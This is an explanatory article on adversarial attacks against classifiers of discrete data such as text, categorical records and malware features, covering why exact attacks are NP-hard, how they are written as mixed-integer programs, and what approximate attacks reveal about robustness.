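# Attacks on discrete data: why the best one is NP-hard to find, and what approximate attacks can say about robustness

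## What is an attack on discrete data, and what would an exact measurement of robustness be?

An adversarial attack on a classifier is a deliberate change to an input that makes the classifier assign the wrong label but preserves the meaning or function that matters to the attacker. A classifier is a trained model that outputs a score, usually a probability, for each label on a fixed list, such as "spam" and "not spam". It is robust on an input if no change within a stated limit makes it err. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) traces the subject back to 2004, when people crafted emails to fool early spam filters. Research later shifted to images, and *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) cites an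 estimate that 70 to 80 percent of the literature concerns deep networks and image data.

Images are convenient to attack because an image is a grid of numbers, and each number can change by a tiny amount. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definition alongside its own. In the standard definition, an image x′ is an adversarial example for x when the classifier gives x′ the attacker's chosen label and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, where ‖x − x′‖ is the size of the change and ε is a small limit. To find x′, the attacker computes the gradient, which lists, for each number in the input, the rate at which the score rises as that number rises. The attacker then moves every number slightly in the direction that helps the attack, and repeats the process.

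A discrete input offers nothing to move a little way. It consists of positions, and each position takes one value from a finite list.

### Words, records and programs

Text is the most familiar case. Lei and colleagues use the sentence "I like to eat lunch in this cafe", with a short list of substitutes for six of its eight words. For example, "like" can become "fancy", "love" or "adore", and "eat" can become "have" or "get". One set of choices gives "I love to have brunch in this eatery". Even these short lists allow 1,296 versions of the sentence, counting the original.

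Categorical records are the rows of a table whose columns hold types instead of quantities, such as a country, a day of the week or the result of a medical test. A fraud detector, for example, might read the email domain attached to a transaction. Kireev and colleagues point out that anyone can switch to a gmail.com address, but switching to rr.com may be impossible because that domain no longer accepts new users. The values exclude one another and have no natural order, as Bao, Han and colleagues (2022) stress in *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs*, so no domain lies between two others.

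Malware detectors often represent a program as a string of bits, each showing whether the program contains a particular feature, typically a call to an operating system function (an API call). The dataset in *On Visual Hallmarks of Robustness to Adversarial Malware* (2018) has 22,761 distinct Windows API calls, so each program becomes a string of 22,761 zeros and ones. In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018), Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues let the attacker change a 0 to a 1 but never a 1 to a 0, because adding a call can leave the malicious behaviour intact, while removing one may break it. Researchers still study this setting, for example in *Learning to Look Benign* (2026), which is about evading detectors by injecting API imports.

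A gradient step on discrete data does not produce a valid input. Suppose a column holds one of four email domains. Models usually store such a column in one-hot form, as four numbers of which exactly one is 1, so the second domain becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). If the gradient favours the third domain, a small step leads to something like (0, 0.9, 0.1, 0), which is nine tenths of one domain and one tenth of another. The model can score this vector, since its first layer only multiplies the entries by weights, but nobody can submit such a record. A smaller step does not help, because the nearest valid alternative is a complete swap away, and the slope at the starting point need not predict the score after that swap. Gradients are still useful as hints, and the attack of Bao and colleagues ranks columns by gradient to decide which ones to try changing.

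### What an exact answer consists of

The *perturbation set* is the collection of all inputs that the attacker may turn the original into. Most definitions include a *budget* m, the largest number of positions the attacker may change. Kireev and colleagues instead give every possible swap a price in money and cap the total. An impossible swap has infinite price, and the price of a swap need not equal the price of its reverse. Kuleshov and colleagues attack a classifier of DNA sequences and allow only substitutions that leave the encoded protein unchanged. Someone has to choose the perturbation set, and a claim of robustness holds only for the set chosen. For example, a spam filter that withstands every attack that changes two words may still be fooled by one that changes three.

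The *score* is the number that the attacker tries to raise, and the attack succeeds when the score reaches a *threshold*. Lei and colleagues take the probability of one particular wrong label as the score. Orsini, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvCat*, take the probability of the likeliest wrong label minus that of the correct one, so their threshold is zero. Write S(x, m) for the perturbation set of input x at budget m, s for the score and τ for the threshold. An exact measurement at x is then the value

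F(x, m) = max { s(x′) : x′ in S(x, m) }.

The classifier is vulnerable at x if F(x, m) is at least τ, because some allowed input then succeeds, and it is robust there otherwise. When whole-number variables represent the swaps, this maximisation becomes what Justin, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning*, call a mixed-integer nonlinear optimisation problem.

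An *exact attack* is a procedure that finds a successful input whenever the perturbation set contains one. It can stop at the first success without computing F exactly, but it can give up only after ruling out every member of the set. An *approximate attack* may miss a successful input. A *certificate* is a proof that no member of the perturbation set succeeds. For a collection of test inputs, the usual summary is *robust accuracy*, the share of inputs for which the classifier labels every member of the perturbation set correctly.

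### A problem small enough to solve by hand

Suppose an attacker can make three optional edits to an input. Write b1 = 1 if the attacker makes edit 1 and b1 = 0 otherwise, and likewise for b2 and b3. Let the score be

0.10 + 0.25 b1 + 0.05 b2 + 0.05 b3 + 0.50 b2 b3,

with success at 0.5. Without any edit the wrong label has probability 0.10. Edit 1 helps noticeably by itself. Edits 2 and 3 do almost nothing alone, but the last term adds 0.50 when both are present, much as two harmless words can form a telling phrase. With a budget of two edits the attacker has seven choices.

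| Edits made | b1, b2, b3 | Score | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0, 0 | 0.10 | no |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.35 | no |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.15 | no |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.15 | no |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.40 | no |
| 1 and 3 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.40 | no |
| 2 and 3 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.70 | yes |

The best attack at budget 2 makes edits 2 and 3 and reaches 0.70, so the classifier is vulnerable. At budget 1, only the first four rows remain, and their highest score is 0.35, so the classifier is robust. Both answers are exact because the table lists every choice. An attacker who tried only the first six of the seven choices would have seen no score above 0.40.

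### How fast the table grows

Complete tables soon become too large to compute in practice. In a text of 100 words with 10 substitutes for each, there are 4,950 ways to choose two words, and each pair allows 10 × 10 replacements, which makes 495,000 ways to change exactly two words. For exactly five words, the count is 75,287,520 × 100,000, or about 7.5 trillion. A computer that scores a thousand texts a second would need a little over eight minutes to score all the two-word changes and almost 240 years to score all the five-word changes.

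In the malware setting of Al-Dujaili and colleagues, an attacker can add any number of features to a program but can't remove any. Each 0 in the string can therefore stay 0 or become 1, so a program with u zeros has 2^u allowed versions, including itself. In their three-feature example, a program written as [1, 0, 0] has four versions and one written as [0, 1, 1] has two. With 22,761 features, a program that contains 100 of them has 2^22,661 versions, a number with 6,822 digits.

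A large number of possible cases does not by itself make a problem hard. Without the last term of the toy score, the best two edits would be those with the largest coefficients, and a computer could find them quickly even among a million edits by sorting the coefficients. The difficulty comes from the interaction between edits 2 and 3, which can't be found by examining edits one at a time. Distinguishing a problem that merely has many cases from one that has no shortcut requires some vocabulary from complexity theory.

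### P, NP and coNP

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* contrasts Euclid's algorithm with trial division. Euclid's algorithm decides whether two numbers share a factor, in a number of steps roughly proportional to their number of digits. Trial division looks for a factor of a number by testing smaller numbers in turn, and each additional binary digit doubles the work. *P* is the class of yes-or-no questions that some method answers in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. By convention, these questions count as quickly solvable.

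*NP* is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have evidence that one can check in polynomial time. "Does the perturbation set contain an input that reaches the threshold?" is such a question if the classifier runs quickly and the rules for allowed edits are easy to check. The evidence is the successful input, which one can check by counting the edits, confirming that each one is on the list, and running the classifier once. It doesn't matter how the attacker found the input. Every question in P is also in NP. Most researchers believe that some questions in NP are not in P, so that their answers are easy to check but hard to find, but nobody has proved it.

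A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. Mathematicians prove this with a *reduction*, a quick translation of a known hard problem into the new one. A textbook example starts from the question of whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause of a logical formula, where each of the n clauses has a form like "p or q or not-r". We draw a triangle for each clause, label its corners with the clause's three terms, and add a line between any two corners in different triangles that contradict each other, such as p and not-p. The new problem is to pick n corners with no line between any two of them. Each triangle can supply only one corner, so the selection takes one term from every clause, and the added lines rule out contradictions. Such a selection exists exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula, so a quick method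 for the new problem would also solve the original one quickly.

To show that finding the best attack is NP-hard, one must translate a known NP-hard problem into an attack on some classifier, as Lei and colleagues did for their general formulation. Translating attacks into a known NP-hard problem would not show that attacks are hard. NP-hardness also describes the worst case. If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time method finds the best attack on every classifier and input of the kind in question, though many particular cases may still be easy.

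Robustness is the opposite question, whether every member of the perturbation set stays below the threshold. This question belongs to *coNP*, the class of problems whose "no" answers have evidence that is quick to check. A "yes" may be harder to verify. The encyclopedia's example is a formula that is true under every assignment. With n variables there are 2^n assignments to cover, and nobody knows a form of proof that is short for all such formulas. If one existed, NP and coNP would be the same class. Most researchers doubt that they are, but this question is also open.

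Some inputs do have short proofs of robustness. At budget 1 in the toy problem, b2 and b3 cannot both be 1, so the last term vanishes, and a single edit can add at most 0.25 to the starting 0.10. This argument is a certificate of robustness, and it does not depend on the table. The same argument would work for a thousand possible edits, however they interact in combination, as long as none of them adds 0.40 or more alone. But no known method is guaranteed to produce a proof of manageable length whenever the classifier is robust.

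### Why a failed attack proves so little

A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust at that input, whichever procedure found it. Failing to find an attack proves robustness there only if the search was exact, because an approximate search can miss an attack that exists.

Most published measurements of robustness come from approximate searches, so they give only an upper bound. Orsini and colleagues assess a classifier by counting how many test decisions their searches flip, and each search stops when it succeeds, reaches its budget or hits a time limit. A flipped decision is a proven weakness, but one that survives may be either sound or vulnerable to an attack that the search didn't find in time.

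Kuleshov and colleagues report that their approximate search cut one neural network's accuracy on gene sequences from 94.6 to 8.9 percent. The second figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy for the substitutions they allowed. At least 91.1 percent of the test sequences are either already misclassified or provably vulnerable, and a better search could only raise that share. They then trained a network to resist small perturbations, and its accuracy under the same attack was 33.9 percent. They take the increase as a sign of improved robustness, which is a reasonable guess, but 33.9 percent is also only an upper bound. The second network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 33.9 percent, and the training may have made successful attacks rarer or only harder for this search to find.

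## How is such an attack written as a mixed-integer nonlinear program?

In an optimisation program, a solver chooses values for variables to maximise or minimise a number, called the objective, while satisfying a set of constraints. In a mixed-integer program, some variables must be whole numbers and others may vary continuously. Justin and colleagues classify these programs by their formulas. A *mixed-integer linear program* (MILP) contains only linear formulas, which multiply variables by fixed numbers and add up the results. A *mixed-integer nonlinear program* (MINLP) may also contain curved functions and products of variables. Their rule of thumb is that current solvers handle linear programs far more easily than general nonlinear ones. Much of the work of writing an attack as a program is therefore replacing nonlinear formulas with linear ones that have the same solutions.

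### What the attacker can choose

Consider a classifier that reads the records of bank customers, with fields such as job, marital status and education. For each field i and each value v on its list, let z(i, v) equal 1 if the altered record has value v in field i, and 0 otherwise. A field with n possible values takes exactly one of them, so

z(i, 1) + z(i, 2) + … + z(i, n) = 1.

These variables are the one-hot form of the record, except that the solver now sets them and may not use fractions.

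One more constraint enforces the attacker's budget. The variable z(i, original) is 1 if field i keeps its original value and 0 if the attacker changes it, so the sum of 1 − z(i, original) over all fields is the number of changes. This sum may not exceed m. If swaps have prices, as in the fraud setting of Kireev and colleagues, the constraint instead multiplies each variable by the price of its swap and caps the total. To rule out an impossible swap, we set its variable to 0 in advance. Similarly, to enforce the malware rule that an attacker may add API calls but never remove them, we set the variable for "present" to 1 for every call the program already makes. In the toy problem, each position has only an original and an edited value, so a single variable per position (b1, b2 or b3) is enough.

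### Rules between fields

Many combinations of allowed values still describe nothing that could exist. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, give examples from a dataset of about 45,000 bank customers. If the bank did not contact a customer during its previous marketing campaign, the outcome of that campaign must be "unknown". A student must be single and at most 35 years old. Such rules translate into linear constraints. The inequality

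z(job, student) ≤ z(marital status, single)

makes the right side 1 whenever the left side is 1, and has no effect when the left side is 0. For the age limit, suppose that no customer is older than 100. Then

age ≤ 35 + 65 × (1 − z(job, student))

limits students to 35 and everyone else to 100.

People wrote those rules by hand. CaFA, a system for attacking classifiers of tabular data, also extracts rules automatically with a technique from database research. These are *denial constraints*, each listing conditions that cannot all hold together. If binary variables q1 to qk indicate which of k conditions hold, the constraint can be written linearly as q1 + … + qk ≤ k − 1. The original constraints compare two records, so Ben-Tov and colleagues fill in the second from the training data, and the resulting rule restricts only the attacked record.

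Extracted rules contain errors. Ben-Tov and colleagues chose 5,000 constraints for the bank data, and 88.3 percent of the genuine test records satisfied all of them. When they altered a record to break one of the handwritten rules, the result violated at least one of the constraints in 75.1 percent of cases. A program built on these constraints would therefore exclude more than a tenth of genuine records from the perturbation set and admit some impossible ones. A solver could correctly report that no allowed record fools the classifier, even though a real customer's record that was wrongly excluded would.

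CaFA is an approximate attack because it does not solve the full program and can miss a successful record. It searches with gradients, rounding the categorical fields to valid values as it goes, and then uses a logic solver called Z3 to repair records that break the extracted rules. Z3 ensures that repaired records obey those rules. Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried to rebuild the attacks on 11 real phishing websites as working pages. Following the extracted rules worked no better there than simply changing few fields, because the rules missed subtle dependencies, such as those between different proportions of links on a page.

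### The complete program

Let z stand for all the binary choices and x for any fields that vary continuously, such as an account balance. The attack then takes this form:

| Part | Formula |
|---|---|
| Objective | maximise the score s(z, x) |
| One value per field | z(i, 1) + … + z(i, n) = 1 for every field i |
| Budget | sum of 1 − z(i, original) over all fields ≤ m |
| Rules between fields | inequalities such as z(job, student) ≤ z(marital status, single) |
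| Ranges | each z(i, v) is 0 or 1, and each x lies within its allowed range |

The continuous fields make the program "mixed". A text or a purely categorical record has none, so its attack is the all-integer special case. Even then, the program often contains continuous variables, because the solver needs the model's intermediate results to calculate the score. These results enter the program as *auxiliary variables*, which the attacker doesn't choose directly.

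The program can instead minimise the total size of the changes, subject to the score reaching the threshold. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) uses this version. Either version can determine whether a classifier is robust at budget m, because it is robust exactly when the smallest successful attack exceeds m.

Everything in the table except the objective is linear, so whether the attack is an MILP or a harder MINLP depends on the model behind s.

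### Neural networks with ReLU units

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit computes a number g, the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. A *rectified linear unit* (ReLU) outputs g if g is positive and 0 otherwise. This function consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero, so a binary variable can select which piece applies.

Fang and Serra (2026), in *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks*, set out the standard encoding. Let h be the output of the unit, k an auxiliary variable that absorbs any negative part, and a a switch that is 1 when the unit is active. The constraints are

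g = w1 x1 + … + wn xn + c

g = h − k

0 ≤ h ≤ H a

0 ≤ k ≤ K (1 − a)

a is 0 or 1.

Here x1 to xn are the inputs of the unit, and w1 to wn and c are numbers fixed by training. H must be an upper bound on g, and K an upper bound on −g.

Suppose g ranges from −2 to 3, so H = 3 and K = 2. If the inputs give g = 1.5, the switch must be 1, because at 0 it would make h = 0 and g = −k, which cannot be positive. Then k = 0 and h = 1.5. If the inputs give g = −1.2, the switch must be 0, because at 1 it would make k = 0 and g = h, which cannot be negative. Then h = 0 and k = 1.2. The constraints therefore make h exactly equal to the ReLU of g.

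H and K are called *big-M constants*. Fang and Serra warn that the formulation is invalid if these constants are too small. In an attack, that could exclude a successful input and lead to a false claim of robustness. Constants that are too large cause numerical trouble and weaken the relaxed problems that solvers rely on. For example, if a relaxation lets the switch take fractional values, setting a = 0.4 at g = 0 allows h = 1.2, although the true output is 0. With H = 30 and K = 20, the same setting allows h = 12. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) adds that standard big-M constraints do not give an exact convex relaxation even for a single unit, so tighter formulations exist.

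To encode a whole network, one repeats these constraints for every unit and feeds each layer's outputs into the next. Some of the networks that Ben-Tov and colleagues attacked have five hidden layers of 128 ReLU units, which would add 640 switches to the attacker's own variables. The network's final output is usually a probability, a curved function of the last weighted sums. With two labels, the solver can instead maximise the wrong label's weighted sum minus the correct label's, because the probability of the wrong label rises with that difference. This keeps the program linear.

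### Tree ensembles

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and ends at a leaf that holds a number. A tree ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees. Such models are common in fraud and malware detection. Kantchelian and colleagues showed how to encode them without big-M constants.

The model in the toy problem is an ensemble of two trees. The first tree returns 0.25 if the attacker made edit 1 and 0 otherwise. The second splits on edit 2 and then on edit 3, and returns 0 if the attacker made neither, 0.05 if exactly one, and 0.60 if both. The score is the sum of the two outputs plus 0.10.

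In the encoding, every distinct question gets a binary variable, and here these are simply b1, b2 and b3. Each leaf gets a variable between 0 and 1 that should equal 1 if the input ends at that leaf. For the second tree, let l00, l01, l10 and l11 be the leaf variables, where l10 belongs to inputs with edit 2 but not edit 3, and so on. The constraints are

l00 + l01 + l10 + l11 = 1

l10 + l11 = b2

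l01 ≤ b3 ≤ 1 − l00

l11 ≤ b3 ≤ 1 − l10

and the tree contributes 0.05 l01 + 0.05 l10 + 0.60 l11 to the score. If b2 = b3 = 1, the second line leaves only l10 and l11, and the last line makes l10 zero, so l11 must be 1 and the tree returns 0.60. Kantchelian and colleagues declare the leaf variables continuous, because the constraints push them to 0 or 1 as soon as the answers to the questions are whole numbers. The solver then has fewer variables to branch on. An attack on purely binary data has thus become a mixed program through its encoding alone.

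### Products

A more direct way to make the toy problem linear is to replace the product b2 b3 with a new variable y and add three constraints:

y ≤ b2, y ≤ b3, y ≥ b2 + b3 − 1.

If either edit is missing, one of the first two constraints makes y at most 0. If both are present, the third makes y at least 1. With y between 0 and 1, it equals b2 b3 in all four cases. The attack becomes

maximise 0.10 + 0.25 b1 + 0.05 b2 + 0.05 b3 + 0.50 y

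subject to b1 + b2 + b3 ≤ m and the three constraints above. This is an MILP with exactly the same solutions as the original problem.

Similar linear constraints handle the product w of a binary variable b and a continuous quantity h between 0 and H. They are w ≤ H b, w ≤ h, w ≥ 0 and w ≥ h − H(1 − b). Such products arise in attacks on graph networks, which classify a graph by passing numerical messages between connected nodes. An attacker who adds or deletes a link switches one of those messages on or off. If the network adds up messages and uses ReLU units, the attack is again an MILP. If it divides the sum by the number of neighbours, which also depends on the attacker's choices, a nonlinear term appears. No set of linear constraints like the one above is exact for a product of two continuous quantities.

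### Why gates and attention stay nonlinear

Recurrent networks read a text one word at a time and keep a running memory. The common gated versions multiply this memory by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much to keep. The gate is typically the sigmoid of a weighted sum u, 1/(1 + e^(−u)). The sigmoid is curved everywhere, which makes the program nonlinear. The program also contains products of continuous variables, because both the gate and the memory depend on earlier words.

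Attention, the central operation of the transformers behind current language models, has both difficulties. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, analyses a single attention head, one of the parallel units that carry out this operation. For a word at a given position, called the query, the head computes a relevance score sj for each word j in its view. The score is a product of one vector derived from the query and another derived from word j. The head then converts the scores into weights by the softmax formula,

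aj = e^sj / (e^s1 + … + e^sn),

and outputs the weighted average of vectors derived from the words. Changing words can therefore alter the two factors of each score, the exponentials, the denominator and the vectors in the average.

In the first layer, the inputs are discrete, so every possible score can be computed in advance. In the text of 100 words with 10 substitutes each, any pair of words has 11 × 11 = 121 possible scores. Products of binary variables can select the right one, which takes 598,950 auxiliary variables for the 4,950 pairs. The exponential and the division remain nonlinear. From the second layer on, the inputs are continuous, and even the scores are products of continuous variables. GPT-2, the 2019 language model on which Ataei tests his methods, also uses curved units instead of ReLU.

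Modellers can avoid some of this by changing the model. Sparsemax, a substitute for softmax, is piecewise linear. Ataei cites earlier work that used mixed-integer programming to find exact worst cases for sparsemax attention. Modellers can also approximate softmax with linear pieces, but an exact attack on the approximation is exact for the original model only if they account for the approximation error. *Successive convex optimization for transformer encoder model predictive control* (2026) deals with the same difficulty in control engineering. It splits attention into the query product, the softmax and the final average, and solves a sequence of convex approximations. Such methods generally find a local optimum, so as attacks they would be approximate.

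Ataei's exact results for softmax attention cover one head at a time. The smallest GPT-2 combines 144 heads with other nonlinear layers, and solving for each head separately does not give the worst input for the whole model.

### Branch and bound

Solvers use *branch and bound* to solve an MILP exactly. They begin with the *relaxation*, which is the same problem but with the whole-number variables allowed to take fractional values. The relaxation still includes every real attack, so its best value is at least as high as that of the best real attack. It is also an ordinary linear program, which solvers handle quickly.

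In the toy problem at budget 1, the best relaxed solution makes half of edit 2 and half of edit 3. Then y can be 0.5, and the score is 0.10 + 0.025 + 0.025 + 0.25 = 0.40. No input corresponds to half an edit, but no real attack can score above 0.40. Since success requires 0.50, the relaxation alone proves that the classifier is robust at budget 1.

To find the exact maximum, the solver picks a variable with a fractional value, say b2, and splits the problem into two branches. With b2 = 0, y must be 0, and the best solution makes edit 1 and scores 0.35. This solution is a real attack, so the solver records it. With b2 = 1, the budget is exhausted and the score is 0.15, so this branch contains nothing better and the search ends with 0.35. The difference of 0.05 between the relaxed and the exact optimum is the *integrality gap*. If the threshold had been 0.38, the relaxation alone could not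 have shown whether the model was robust, and the solver would have had to split on b2 to prove that it was.

At budget 2, the relaxation reaches 0.70 with b2 = b3 = y = 1. This is a real attack, so the solver can stop without splitting.

On larger problems, the solver keeps splitting and discards any branch whose relaxed value is no better than the best attack found so far. If it stops early, the true maximum lies between the value of the best attack found and the highest relaxed value among the open branches. In the worst case, the number of branches doubles with each additional binary variable. In practice, difficulty depends largely on the strength of the relaxation, which, according to Justin and colleagues, often predicts difficulty better than the number of variables does.

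The encoding matters for the same reason. In the tree version of the toy problem, making half of edit 2 and half of edit 3 allows l11 = 0.5 and l01 = 0.5, so the relaxed value at budget 1 is 0.425, compared with 0.40 in the product version, even though the two programs agree on every actual input. Both bounds prove robustness at the threshold of 0.50, but at 0.41 only the product version would have done so without branching.

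Nonlinear programs can be harder to solve because their relaxations may be nonconvex and have many local optima. In that case, solvers replace the curves and products with looser convex bounds, and they split the ranges of continuous variables as well as binary ones.

### What exact solving costs

Tree ensembles are the most favourable case for exact verification among widely used models. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) describes it as generally possible for them, although it takes a lot of computation, in contrast to state-of-the-art neural networks. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang et al., 2019) cites a figure of up to an hour for a single adversarial example, depending on the size of the model. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2019) reports about 10 minutes per example for an ensemble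 of 200 trees that classifies handwritten digits. The method introduced in that paper, which proves bounds instead of always finding the exact answer, took 12.6 seconds. On one machine, a test set of 1,000 inputs would take almost 42 days at an hour each, about a week at 10 minutes each, and three and a half hours at 12.6 seconds each.

These averages hide large differences between models. Kantchelian and colleagues used Gurobi, a commercial solver, to attack classifiers that tell handwritten 2s from 6s. The pixels vary continuously, but a tree only compares them with fixed thresholds, so the search is over a finite number of cases. For ordinary ensembles, including one with 1,000 trees, they computed optimal attacks on 100 test images. They then trained a hardened ensemble of 1,000 deeper trees on more than 11 million attacked images. On this model, the search was still opening new branches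 after a day on a six-core machine. They instead started the solver from the result of a fast greedy search and used the best attack it had found after an hour.

That result gives only an upper bound on the number of pixels an attacker must change. Kantchelian and colleagues found the hardened ensemble more robust by this measure than the previous best model, a support vector machine, but they had attacked that model with an approximate search too. They were therefore comparing two upper bounds, and the support vector machine could actually be the more robust model. Exact solving worked on the fragile ensembles but failed on the one that seemed robust, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to certify hardened models.

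Programs that remain nonlinear can become too hard for a solver at far smaller sizes. *Generating Poisoning Attacks Against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who adds false records to the training data, rather than altering an input to a finished model, to make the model's later predictions as wrong as possible. The model is a ridge regression, a linear formula that predicts a number, such as a house price, and is trained with a penalty on large weights.

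The attacker's variables are again one-hot binary choices for the categorical fields and continuous values for the numerical ones. The weights are now variables too, because they depend on the false records. For ridge regression, a set of equations determines the best weights exactly, so Guedes-Ayala and colleagues add these equations as constraints. The equations contain terms in which a weight is multiplied by one or two entries of the false records. When a term has two binary entries, it can be made linear by the kind of substitution used for b2 b3, but continuous entries leave nonlinear products.

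Gurobi could solve this program to optimality only with at most two features of each type and one false record. With up to three false records, its solutions improved very slowly and were no better than those found by optimising the numerical fields locally. On datasets of the usual size, it never got past the first relaxation. One of those datasets, on house prices, has 35 numerical and 19 categorical fields, and the smallest attack Guedes-Ayala and colleagues wanted to study adds 12 false records to 300 genuine ones. They instead used a heuristic that alternates between adjusting the numbers and flipping the categories. These results don't show how a solver would perform against a trained classifier, whose weights stay fixed during the attack.

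### A formulation is not a proof of hardness

Easy problems can also be written as MINLPs, so the format doesn't explain why attacks on discrete data are hard. Without its interaction term, the toy problem is still a mixed-integer program, but sorting solves it. An attack on a single decision tree fits the encoding of Kantchelian and colleagues, yet Chen, Zhang and colleagues solve it in time proportional to the size of the tree. Their algorithm computes the smallest change that leads to each leaf, then picks the leaf with a wrong label that needs the smallest change.

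The worst case can be quick to compute even when the formula is nonlinear. Ataei shows this for one attention head when each word may change freely within a list of substitutes. Fix the query word, and let sj be the attention score of word j and hj its contribution to the output. The output is then the sum of e^sj hj divided by the sum of e^sj. It is at least λ exactly when the sum of e^sj (hj − λ) is at least 0. Each term of this sum depends on only one word, so the attacker can choose the best substitute for each word separately. Repeating the test for different values of λ locates the maximum, and repeating the search for each substitute of the query word covers all cases. For 100 words with 11 options each, the method needs about 12,000 scores, while the number of possible texts has 105 digits.

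A solver's slowness is also only weak evidence that the problem is hard, since a better encoding or a special-purpose algorithm may be faster. The evidence is stronger for tree ensembles, because Kantchelian and colleagues proved by reduction that the problem is NP-hard.

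## Which hardness results have been proved, and what do they assume?

A proof by reduction applies to every encoding and every algorithm. How much it matters in practice depends on the classifier the reduction builds and the changes it allows the attacker to make. Lei and colleagues give a reduction for discrete attacks in general that is short enough to work through with small numbers.

### Subset sum

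The starting point is the *subset sum* problem, which is NP-hard. The task is to decide, given a list of whole numbers and a target W, whether some of the numbers add up to exactly W. If the list is 3, 7, 12 and 20, a target of 22 can be reached because 3 + 7 + 12 = 22, but 25 cannot, and the nearest totals are 23 and 27.

To turn this into an attack, Lei and colleagues use a text of n words and a classifier that represents each word by a vector, called its embedding, and adds up the vectors. The embedding of word i has s_i in its first entry and zeros elsewhere, and every substitute's embedding is all zeros. Keeping word i therefore adds s_i to the total, and replacing it adds 0.

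Let the score be minus the squared distance between the total and W. The score is at most 0, and the attacker can reach 0 exactly when some of the numbers add up to W. In the example with W = 22, the attacker replaces only the fourth word. With W = 25, the best attack scores −4. So a fast method for finding the best attack would also solve every subset sum problem quickly.

The formula in the appendix of Lei and colleagues has a maximum of the squared distance where this argument needs a minimum. This is probably a slip, because they describe the goal as the best approximation of the target. Taken literally, the formula makes the problem easy, because the total farthest from W is always either the smallest or the largest one. The attacker only has to compare two options, replacing no words and replacing all of them. With W = 22, these give totals of 0 and 42, and 0 is farther away.

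Lei and colleagues claim that the problem is NP-hard even for some convex classifiers, meaning those whose score curves upwards. With the slip corrected, their proof covers a concave score instead, because squared distance is convex but minus the squared distance is concave. The claim about convex scores is still true, as can be shown using the *maximum cut* problem. This NP-hard problem is to divide the points of a graph into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. If the bit b_i records the group of point i, the number of such links is the sum of (b_i − b_j)² over all links. This sum is a convex function of the bits, and an attacker who flips bits to maximise it is solving maximum cut.

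The proof also lets the attacker change all n words. The general formulation limits the attacker to m changes, but the reduction needs m = n, so it doesn't show that an attack limited to three changes in a 100-word text is hard to find.

### Hard only when the numbers are large

When the numbers are small, subset sum can be solved by going through them one at a time and keeping a list of the totals reached so far. After 3, the totals are 0 and 3. After 7, they are 0, 3, 7 and 10. After 12, they are 0, 3, 7, 10, 12, 15, 19 and 22, which already includes the target. Totals above the target W can be dropped, so the list never needs more than W + 1 entries, and the method takes roughly n × W steps. If the embeddings were 16-bit whole numbers, a text of 100 words could not have a total above about 6.6 million, so the method would need at most about 655 million steps, which takes a computer seconds.

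This does not contradict NP-hardness, because complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input. A 50-digit target takes only 50 characters to write down, but its list of totals could have 10^50 entries. Subset sum is *weakly NP-hard*, meaning that it is hard only if the numbers can be enormous compared with the length of the input. A *strongly NP-hard* problem stays hard even when all its numbers are small.

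A weak hardness result provides little evidence about trained models, because they store their weights with limited precision. A list of every reachable combination of totals could become unmanageably large for real embeddings, which have hundreds of entries, but the reduction doesn't show this because it uses only one entry.

### Is an attack a knapsack problem?

The same distinction applies to a common claim. Orsini and colleagues describe attacks on categorical data as "in nature an NP-hard knapsack problem", citing earlier work. The knapsack problem is to find the most valuable selection of items within a spending limit, given each item's price and value.

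An attack has this form if edits have different prices and each adds a fixed amount to the score, regardless of the others. Suppose three edits cost 6, 5 and 5 euros and add 0.35, 0.25 and 0.25, and the budget is 10 euros. The first edit has the largest gain and the largest gain per euro, but it leaves only 4 euros, too little for either of the others. The other two cost exactly 10 euros and together add 0.50. This situation could arise in fraud detection with the priced swaps of Kireev and colleagues.

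Orsini and colleagues instead limit the number of changes, so every edit counts equally. If the gains add up, sorting the edits by gain solves the problem. If edits interact, as edits 2 and 3 do in the toy problem, the attack isn't a knapsack problem, because items in a knapsack have fixed values. Calling it one therefore overstates the difficulty of the simplest attacks and understates that of the general case. Even where the knapsack label fits, the problem is only weakly NP-hard. With a limit of 1,000 euros, prices in whole euros, and one possible swap in each of 50 fields, an attacker can find the best attack in about 50,000 steps by tabulating the best gain for each amount spent.

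A hardness proof also has to translate the knapsack problem into an attack, not the reverse. *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) does this for ensembles of *stumps*, which are trees with a single test. Each stump tests a different numerical feature, and each feature stands for one item. The attacker has a limit on the total distance moved, added up across features in any of the usual ways. The result does not cover a limit on the largest single change, because the attacker can then treat each feature separately.

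The items use different amounts of the budget because some features have to move farther than others before a stump's output changes. Bit flips are all the same size, so when the stumps test bits and the budget limits the number of flips, sorting is enough to find the best attack.

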